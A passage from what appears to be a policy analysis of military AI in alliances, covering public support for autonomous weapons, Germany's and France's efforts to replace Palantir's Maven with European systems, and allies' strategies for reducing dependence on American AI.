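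| **AI informs people** | Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identify possible targets for air strikes |
| **AI recommends, people decide** | Suggest safe evacuation routes | Suggest attack options during combat |
| **AI acts** | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan, where overall support was higher. Fully autonomous killing was rated lowest everywhere, but it was not overwhelmingly unpopular. Its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, which fits the British result.)

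After allowing for other attitudes, the researchers found almost no connection between support for military AI and objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. They had expected people who objected to be less supportive. They measured the objection with three statements, such as that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, and support by people's average rating of all six uses. Someone who scored two points higher on the objection would rate military AI only about 0.02 points lower, while someone who scored two points higher on belief in the general benefits of AI would rate it about 0.9 points higher. People who were readier to use military force were also more supportive.

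The objection had almost no effect on average support across the six uses (a standardised effect of −0.02) because it applied mainly to one of them, fully autonomous killing. People with stronger objections were clearly less supportive of that use (−0.17). Someone can consistently oppose it and still approve of a program that reads satellite images. The effect was negative for the lethal uses as a group (−0.08) but slightly positive for the non-lethal ones (0.04), so the two partly cancelled out.

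Also contrary to expectations, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these respondents may want their own army to have a technology they fear in other hands, or may regard AI as powerful in every respect. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study covers neither Japan nor South Korea, so it cannot show whether South Koreans have changed their minds since 2018. The German figures are not directly comparable either, because the older survey asked whether people opposed a weapon, while the newer one asked how appropriate they found what it called a defence system, which probably sounds less threatening. Still, the newer results suggest that an allied government can buy targeting software without much public resistance, as long as it can truthfully say that a person decides whom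 to kill.

### The cost of restraint to the alliance

Restraint can weaken deterrence if an adversary knows that an ally's weapons will not fire in some situations. Suppose 30 uncrewed boats guard a convoy, and ten of them belong to a country that requires an officer to confirm every target. If an enemy jams the radio links, those ten boats cannot fire, and the patron has to send ten more or accept the greater risk. Allies that could not drop precision-guided bombs over Kosovo in 1999 similarly left most of the campaign to others. A patron is likely to be more annoyed by an ally that chooses not to contribute than by one that cannot.

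Allies' policies generally allow defences to fire automatically under human supervision, which weakens the argument that restraint would make them too slow. If an officer had to approve each shot and took 15 seconds each time, they could approve only 20 shots while 60 drones attacked a port over five minutes. Allied navies have had automatic defences for decades. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a rapid-firing ship's gun, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Restraint limits allies most in their use of weapons that search for targets far from their operators, such as long-range drones and submarines.

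Restraint also lowers the risk of entrapment. An uncrewed boat that needs an officer's approval before firing is less likely to sink a fishing vessel and start a crisis for the ally that owns it and the patron that has promised to defend that ally. The benefit is smaller if the patron runs its own autonomous weapons from a base on the ally's territory. An adversary might fire at the base whatever rules the ally's army follows, so the ally would need to set conditions on the patron's operations as well as limits on its own weapons.

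Supporters of restraint also argue that it preserves legitimacy, meaning the acceptance that a war needs from voters, courts and other governments. The Netherlands has seen how a mistaken strike can damage it. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019, and the defence minister nearly lost her job over it. An independent inquiry found in 2025 that the Dutch had depended heavily on American intelligence and had little ability to check it. AI was not to blame, but an ally that accepts targets from a patron's software could likewise have to answer to its own parliament for a judgement it could not examine.

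Neither side has much direct evidence. No adversary is known to have attacked an ally because its rules on AI were too strict, and no autonomous weapon is known to have drawn a patron into a war. But the two arguments concern different limits. A ban on weapons that seek out and attack people without human supervision gives up fairly little military capability in peacetime and avoids the mistakes most likely to start a crisis. Requiring an officer's approval even to shoot down missiles would give up a lot, and hardly any ally has adopted such a rule.

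### Germany loosens its rules

Germany debated for most of a decade whether to arm its drones. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, blocked missiles for the Heron TP, a large drone leased from Israel, because they wanted more public debate. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bundestag committees approved the missiles. The Social Democrats were by then leading the government.

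Germany's Social Democrats and their partners had already agreed in November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to allow armed drones under strict conditions, mainly to protect German soldiers abroad. The war probably made the decision quicker and less controversial. It had a clearer effect on loitering munitions, which German governments had long avoided. In 2025 the armed forces ordered their first ones for testing from the German companies Helsing and Stark. Germany has loosened its rules on arming drones much more than its rules on human control, since it still says that a person must decide on each attack.

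The nine-country survey fits this modest shift. In Germany, Finland, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI, but the differences were small. A German who trusted Russia three points less on the seven-point scale would rate military AI about 0.12 points higher.

Governments under military threat may still support international limits on weapons. Ukraine has strong reason to want weapons that work under jamming, yet it was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may want protection from Russian drones that choose their own targets. It may also have expected Russia to block the protocol, which would leave Ukraine's own weapons unrestricted.

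## How allies reduce their dependence

Germany bought its first loitering munitions from German companies, and in 2026 its armed forces also looked for European targeting software. Like several other allies, Germany wants to rely less on American technology while keeping American protection. An ally can do this in several ways, but each means spending money, giving up some military capability or losing goodwill in Washington.

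### Four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) groups the options into four categories. The paper is mostly about civilian AI, but armed forces face much the same choices.

| Strategy | What the state does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialise** | Becomes indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands, whose company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines | The speciality may lose its value, or a foreign company may buy it |
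| **Align** | Commits to one superpower's technology in return for access | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| **Share** | Pools money, computers and purchasing with other states | The European Union | Agreement takes time, and members still rely on American cloud companies |
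| **Hedge** | Combines several countries' products and builds a few critical ones at home | Japan | Integration is expensive, and every supplier may grow suspicious |

Specialising gives an ally something to bargain with, but it can also attract the patron's demands. The Netherlands has restricted sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China since 2019, largely because Washington pressed it to, though the Dutch government shared some of the American concerns. The Netherlands has the strongest position in the chip supply chain, but it has mostly used that position to do what the United States asked.

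Ukraine's speciality is battlefield data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds over 5 million labelled images, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*, and Ukraine lets foreign partners train AI on such data under controlled conditions. That gives companies and governments a reason to keep working with Ukraine, though Ukraine still uses Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan long-range strikes.

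For allies that align with the dominant power, Chatham House recommends "informed dependence". The ally writes down the conditions under which the supplier may suspend service, and keeps enough engineers to test what it receives. Small states may have no better option, since they cannot afford to build their own AI and may have too little to offer a group of states that share theirs.

The states that Chatham House calls hedgers buy a mix of American, European and Chinese products. Few treaty allies would accept Chinese components in a targeting system, so allies that hedge in military software usually use the American product inside NATO and a different one at home.

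### Germany looks for another supplier

In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who commands the German military's cyber forces, said that he did not currently see Germany using Palantir's software. His reason, according to wallstreet-online's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software*, was that Palantir's employees operate Maven at NATO, and he found it unimaginable to give industry staff access to Germany's national data. Palantir replied that customers can install and use its software without its employees on site, according to Naanoo's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen*.

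Daum and the company's spokesman could both be right, because Daum was describing how NATO runs Maven and the spokesman was describing how Germany could run it. Germany could have asked Palantir for an offer that excluded Palantir's staff, and its preference for looking elsewhere suggests that the staff were not its only worry. A Turkish news report, *Alman ordusundan ABD'li Palantir'e "veri güvenliği" engeli*, notes that German press analyses attribute much of the resistance to Palantir's ties with the US government and its intelligence services.

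Germany still uses Maven through NATO. Daum said that his forces use the results the alliance gets from it. German officers at NATO's headquarters can therefore keep working with Palantir's product while the army at home uses something else.

Germany's search has moved slowly. In April the military had narrowed about 20 applicants for a secure data cloud to three: Almato and Orcrist from Germany, and ChapsVision from France. By September it was evaluating 30 tools for faster battlefield decisions, most of them German. It is unclear how these relate to the three finalists. The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reports that Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. In November a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the shortlist was down to a handful and that Palantir was not on it.

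The same person said that the remaining products would not match Palantir's but should meet about 80 per cent of Germany's needs within a year, CNA reports. This is one anonymous estimate, made before any prototype existed, and it is unclear which fifth would be missing. A brigade could manage without some of the planning tools, but it would be badly hampered without a function that matched targets to available weapons. If the figure meant that the German system would be worth 80 per cent as much as the American one, the break-even calculation would favour the German system once the chance of losing the American one passed 20 per cent. The German system may be worth more than that, since Palantir's product probably does some things Germany does not need.

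Helsing, a Munich company that has supplied drones to Ukraine, launched a program called Clarity on 11 November 2026. Hundreds of specialised AI agents analyse satellite images, drone video, signals and written reports. They cross-check sources, give a confidence level and recommend a response. Users can see the evidence for each conclusion, and people approve every strike. Helsing's technology chief, Robert Fink, previously helped develop Palantir's software, according to Infostart's *Új, európai fejlesztésű hadiipari AI-platform a piacon, versenyre kelhet a Palantirral* (2026).

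Helsing has offered to supply an initial version of Clarity within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, the unit most likely to fight Russia. CNA's *Helsing enters market for battlefield software built on combat data* notes that the company did not disclose whether any army already uses Clarity or when it will enter service. Maven, by contrast, has been in operational use for years. A trial with the brigade would reveal much more about Clarity than the launch did, especially if the brigade had to exchange targets with a NATO headquarters running Maven. Palantir has warned that staying outside Maven could make it harder for Germany to operate with its allies. The German military denies this, though its army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, listed interoperability among the open questions because "we always fight in alliances".

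Germany's schedule is tight. NATO took fifteen months to go from buying Maven to full technical capability. If Germany signs a contract at the end of 2026 and works at the same pace, it will have a complete system in spring 2028, less than a year before the date by which NATO officials think Russia might be able to mount a large attack.

### France's Arcadia

France is further along, having launched Arcadia in 2025 as its answer to Maven. Boursorama's *IA de défense* describes three layers. The lowest is a cloud that runs in large French data centres and on smaller servers that fit in a command post, ship or vehicle. The smaller servers can work alone when an enemy jams their link to the rest. The middle layer is Artemis.IA, a data platform that French military intelligence has used since 2023. The top layer is a set of applications for tasks such as targeting, video and sharing a common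 map.

A French officer compared the aim to iOS, Apple's phone operating system, which runs many companies' applications. If it works, the ministry could replace a disappointing targeting program without rebuilding the cloud it runs on. Wei and Shu's design similarly lets a state replace one AI model with another.

Alexandre Lahousse, the deputy head of France's procurement agency, told Reuters that a field version of France's replacement for Maven would be ready by mid-2027. An AFP report carried by Boursorama says deployment will start at the end of 2027 with messaging and file sharing, with logistics and targeting added later. Both dates could be right if a few units get a working version early and the rest wait. Either way, France probably won't have a full replacement across its forces before 2028. Even that timeline calls for caution, because France's Artemis programme went through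 years of delays, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*

France has offered its neighbours Arcadia, an alternative to Maven. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, said European partners tell him they took Maven only because there was nothing else and would choose a European system if one existed (Vlădescu, 2026, *Franța va testa cu NATO alternativa la Maven Smart, Arcadia*). Governments have reason to tell a French general this even if they don't mean it, so a signed order would be better evidence.

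Germany is wary of Arcadia, France's rival to Palantir. In internal notes seen by Politico, the German government complains that Arcadia's technology and data come only from French companies (Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus). TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* adds that Berlin does not want Arcadia to undermine Germany's own data platform. In July 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to explore a joint European system, but their declaration named both Arcadia and "comparable German solutions", leaving the choice between them for later.

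According to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026), the European Commission decided that Arcadia was too exclusively French to qualify as a common European project. The projects that won money each involve around ten companies from several countries. France lost €3.3 million in grants that the Commission had set aside, but it can apply again.

Sharing raises the same objection as buying American systems, because a German general who relied on Arcadia would depend on France. But the risk is probably smaller. In the 2019 Treaty of Aachen, France and Germany promised to help each other if either is attacked, with armed force if necessary. A war with Russia would also probably involve both countries, so their interests are less likely to diverge in it than American and German ones.

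### The Dutch target

The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. Derk Boswijk, the minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that the replacement would probably combine products from Dutch and other European companies. He said Europe knows a lot about AI and decision-making, but that the knowledge is very fragmented.

Boswijk's two-year deadline is a goal, and the military was still meeting possible suppliers in November. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reported in July on an earlier, looser pledge by the Dutch defence minister to switch to European providers when possible. The two-year deadline is easier to check, and parliament can hold the government to it in 2028.

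Combining products suits a country that cannot afford its own Arcadia, but someone still has to make them work together. NATO chose Maven largely because Palantir had already done that work. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) argued that a NATO-wide approach was the only viable way at the time to protect the allies' sovereignty. The number of European suppliers has since grown, which weakens the argument that allies lack alternatives, but connecting a dozen national systems would take a great deal of work by NATO.

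### What still comes from America

Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation thinks Europeans use "digital sovereignty" for three problems with different remedies: depending on a single supplier, depending on infrastructure from outside Europe, and keeping control of their own data. Adevărul's *Europa, în genunchi în fața gigantului Palantir* reports the distinction from his interview with Politico. The table applies this distinction to three systems, based largely on statements by their makers and owners.

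| System | Suppliers | Infrastructure | Control of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maven at NATO** | Palantir, with links to other companies' programs | NATO's own servers, with many images from American satellites | NATO owns the data, but Palantir's staff help to run the system |
| **Clarity** | Helsing | The customer's own servers, probably with American AI chips | The customer |
| **Arcadia** | Several companies, all of them French | French data centres and mobile servers, probably with American AI chips | The French ministry |

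Replacing Palantir with Helsing would give Germany more control over its data and put the software beyond Washington's control. Germany would still depend on a single company, which could raise its prices or go bankrupt. Arcadia spreads that risk over several companies. Neither option removes the dependence on foreign hardware.

The French armed forces' AI supercomputer shows how a state can reduce its dependence while still buying from an American company. The armed forces ministry ordered it in 2024 from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange. According to the Ministère des Armées (2024), the machine has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance maintain it. The supercomputer, named Asgard, began operating in September 2025 (OECD, *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer*, 2025). The US government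 cannot switch it off, but it could block the sale of replacement parts and of the next machine.

Owning the hardware slows the effects of a cutoff. If a ministry had 1,000 AI chips and 5 per cent failed each year, it would still have about 857 after three years without deliveries. A headquarters that rented the same capacity from an American cloud company could lose all of it in an afternoon. The ministry would have time to negotiate or look for another source, though its computers would fall behind those of countries that could still buy new ones.

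Allies need to check separately whether the AI model depends on the dominant power. A December 2025 agreement lets all French forces use Mistral's models, which the company says will run on French infrastructure and adapt to the forces' own data (LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*). But Mistral depends increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as an investor and customer, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). An American order against Mistral would leave French forces with the copies they already had, but might well delay the next version.

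French officers cite the American CLOUD Act as a reason to keep data away from Palantir. Jérôme Bordelles, a retired general who handled digital affairs for the French general staff, told AFP that the US government can, on request, directly access any data put into such a company's system. That overstates the law, which usually requires a warrant or other legal process, and Palantir says it cannot reach customers' data without their permission. Using a European supplier removes this legal route, and running an American program on a closed French network with only French staff could remove it too.

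### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has already partly reduced its dependence on American technology with its KF-21 fighter jet. In 2015 the United States refused to give it four key technologies for the planned jet, including an advanced radar, so South Korean engineers developed their own. This took more time and money, but South Korea now owns the radar. The aircraft still flies on American engines, and Seoul needs Washington's permission to export it.

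South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete in building a national AI model. Brookings reports that the country's science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The South Korean models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones, though the country spent far less on them. They are civilian, and nobody has shown that one could run a headquarters in a war with North Korea. They would still give the army a starting point if it lost access to American models, because South Korean companies hold the weights.

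Japan's government has backed Noetra, a venture with 44 companies and organisations as investors, to build AI models for robots, factories and other machinery. Japanese robots could then run on Japanese models trained with Japanese data. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export restrictions could still stop the project from expanding.

Japan is developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy. One of its main demands was the freedom to modify the jet without asking anyone's permission, which it had lacked with American-designed fighters, though it kept buying F-35s at the same time. Japan may find it harder to gain the same freedom with targeting software, because most of its plans assume that American forces will fight alongside its own and that the two will exchange data constantly. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) ranks Japan and South Korea as partly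 sovereign in AI, ahead of Britain and the EU, and well ahead of Australia, which remains largely dependent. The ranking covers energy, chips and minerals as well as models, so it provides little information about any one weapon.

### Import the best and keep a fallback

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that trying to build frontier models would be a waste for any country except the United States and China, because the others have too little capital, energy, computing power and talent, and the leaders keep advancing. A national champion that is always a generation behind can even do harm. Its government hears that the project is going well, waits another year, and meanwhile makes its own offices use the inferior product.

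Leicht considers second-best AI a military danger, because attackers will have stolen or open models that are nearly as good as the best. He therefore wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with American developers, and to prepare separately for three dangers:

- **Rising prices or worse service.** The importer keeps its own surrounding software and makes sure it can change models.
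- **A shortage of computing power.** The exporter may keep scarce capacity for itself, as an oil producer might. The importer spreads its contracts over data centres in several countries and builds some of its own.
- **A complete cutoff.** The importer runs its most sensitive work in secure national data centres and keeps a weaker model available from a trusted ally. Leicht suggests that European states could jointly maintain a company like Mistral for this purpose.

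The proposal costs less than independence and gives the ally better AI on ordinary days, but it depends on the agreement holding. Leicht calls a cutoff a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business. Yet the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without any war or notable quarrel with its allies. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A government evidently may restrict access without treating the decision as grave, and a framework agreement with a company would not have overridden the order.

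Brookings accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China across the board, and does not want allies to try. It wants them to have enough capacity, portability, choice and bargaining power that losing one supplier does not force a government to obey. Portability means being able to move data and programs to another cloud or model. Brookings would have countries share expensive work such as large training runs, while each keeps its own applications. It sees the best opening in robotics and industry, where American companies are less dominant and buyers such as power grid operators and hospitals care who controls the system.

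It acknowledges that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. By comparison, five American technology companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. The EU's latest tender for AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money.

Leicht and Brookings disagree mainly about whether allies should pay for large training runs of their own. Neither position is an argument against what Germany and France are doing with command software. Maven is valuable mainly because it connects data, and a European program could do that while using an American frontier model for the hardest analysis and a Mistral model when the American one was unavailable. Insisting on the European model every day to keep its maker in business would be the expensive mistake Leicht describes.

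Allies' bargaining power is harder to judge. The American AI industry needs Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, among other things. Brookings advises against using these to pressure Washington, partly because that would invite a confrontation. But an ally that can never make a credible threat gains less from its position than one would expect from the trade figures. Its advantage may come mostly from Washington's own recognition that an order cutting off an ally could also hurt American companies.

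### What Washington offers

The United States wants to keep its foreign AI customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. According to Mulani, the commercial reason for the program is that China already sells such packages, while American companies have tended to sell the parts separately.

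A package saves the buyer the work of integration, but one government could then cut off every layer at once. Mulani calls what both superpowers sell "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", meaning AI capability on terms that build in dependence on the provider. He wants Washington to make its version more attractive and recommends tying chip export permissions to membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a report Leicht co-authored, also sets out how Washington could promote such exports. An ally could accept a package and still insist on holding some of the model weights and connecting other companies' software.

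Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June after France initially objected. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell governments they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. The draft was probably aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but it does not name China and could also cover a European or Japanese project.

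Brookings expects the United States to put pressure on any serious joint effort by the allies. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security relationships to discourage governments from joining. The most exposed allies would find the security pressure hardest to resist.

American companies are also applying pressure. On 27 November, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told European journalists that those responsible for innovation policy were either incompetent or unwilling to make hard decisions (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Louis Mosley, the company's international chief, still hopes to win Germany over with software that works today. Mosley's argument is the better one, and a German prototype in 2027 will be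 its first real test.

### Buying from China

An ally or partner can also buy weapons from its patron's rival. For much of the 2010s the United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It let the Emirates have an unarmed version of the Predator, but all three countries bought armed drones from China. None of them has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, though all rely on it heavily for weapons and protection.

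Buyers of Chinese drones gained freedom from American conditions. According to UN investigators, the Emirates used their Wing Loong drones in Libya despite an arms embargo. The drones themselves were less satisfactory. Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale in 2019, about three years after getting them. A US inspector general's report that year found that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for missions.

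Buying Chinese drones did little harm to these governments' relations with Washington. American aid to Jordan rose from $1.275 billion a year under a 2018 agreement to $1.45 billion a year under the next one. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its drone export rules, partly to compete with China, and then approved the sale of armed MQ-9Bs to the Emirates. Their purchases from China may even have helped persuade Washington to sell its own drones.

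Washington reacted differently when Chinese technology came near its own. It had approved 50 F-35s for the Emirates along with the drones, but then sought assurances about Chinese access and about Huawei's equipment in the country's phone network. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021. The Emirati AI company G42 promised to remove Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Turkey, a treaty ally, took delivery of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles in 2019, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme because it feared that the S-400's radar could be used to work out how to detect the jet.

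A Chinese drone can be kept apart from American equipment and data, but a Chinese targeting program would need the army's data to work, and some of that data would come from the United States. A treaty ally that bought such a program should therefore expect to be treated more like Turkey than like Jordan.

An ally could reduce its dependence by keeping an open Chinese model on its own servers as a backup. These models cost very little and are nearly as capable as the best models, and Beijing could not switch off a copy that the ally ran itself. The ally would still have to worry about what the developer had trained the model to do, and about whether Washington would keep sharing intelligence with an army that used it.

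### Whether hedging weakens the guarantee

An ally that reduces its dependence may also lose some of its patron's protection. In Morrow's account, a major power protects a minor one in exchange for bases and influence. If the ally stops buying American software, Washington loses sales and some of its influence over how the ally fights. A president who already wants to leave the alliance can point to the ally's new systems as proof that it no longer needs help. If the two armies' software does not connect, American forces will also find it harder to help the ally.

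Supporters of hedging reply that an ally that can fight without American data is a better partner. The patron can help it at lower cost, or turn to another war for a few weeks without losing the one the ally is fighting. In Bradley Smith's model, arms can also reassure an ally that might otherwise start a war while its patron is still committed. The Trump administration has itself told Europeans to take on much more of their own defence.

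A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose an ally is certain to hold out if its patron helps and has a 30 per cent chance of holding out alone. Better systems of its own would raise that chance to 50 per cent.

| Patron's chance of helping at first | Ally's chance of holding out without its own systems | How far the patron's chance can fall before the new systems leave the ally worse off |
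|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 93% | To 86% |
| **60%** | 72% | To 44% |

An ally that trusts its patron should hedge cautiously, because a fall of more than four points in the patron's willingness to help would cancel the benefit of hedging. An ally that already has serious doubts can risk a fall of up to sixteen points. Hedging therefore makes most sense for governments with the least to lose by annoying Washington, and a public quarrel with the United States tends to put more governments in that position.

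France is the most encouraging precedent, because it built its own nuclear force without losing American protection. In 1962 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara publicly called small independent nuclear forces dangerous and not credible. France built one regardless, and in 1966 it left NATO's integrated command. In 1974 the allies, including the United States, declared that the British and French nuclear forces strengthened NATO's overall deterrence, and by then the United States was secretly helping France with its missiles. But Estonia or Taiwan could not count on the same protection. France had West Germany and a large American army between itself and the Soviet Union, so the United States could hardly defend Germany without also defending France.

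How an ally reduces its dependence probably matters as much as whether it does. If a European program meets NATO's standards, the patron loses some sales, but the two armies can still fight together. Vandier has also pressed the supplier for compatibility, demanding that Palantir show that Maven can work with other companies' products. He scheduled the first test of Maven with Arcadia for 27 October 2026, during an exercise in Latvia.

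An ally can also make up for the lost sales by buying other American arms. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Baltic foreign ministers that Washington wanted American companies to keep taking part in European arms purchases, Reuters reported, even as the administration was telling Europe to do more for itself. Germany has ordered 35 F-35s, which are worth far more than a software contract, so it remains a large customer. But the order also keeps Germany dependent on American mission data for the aircraft that matter most to the American security guarantee, since they will carry the American nuclear bombs stored in Germany.
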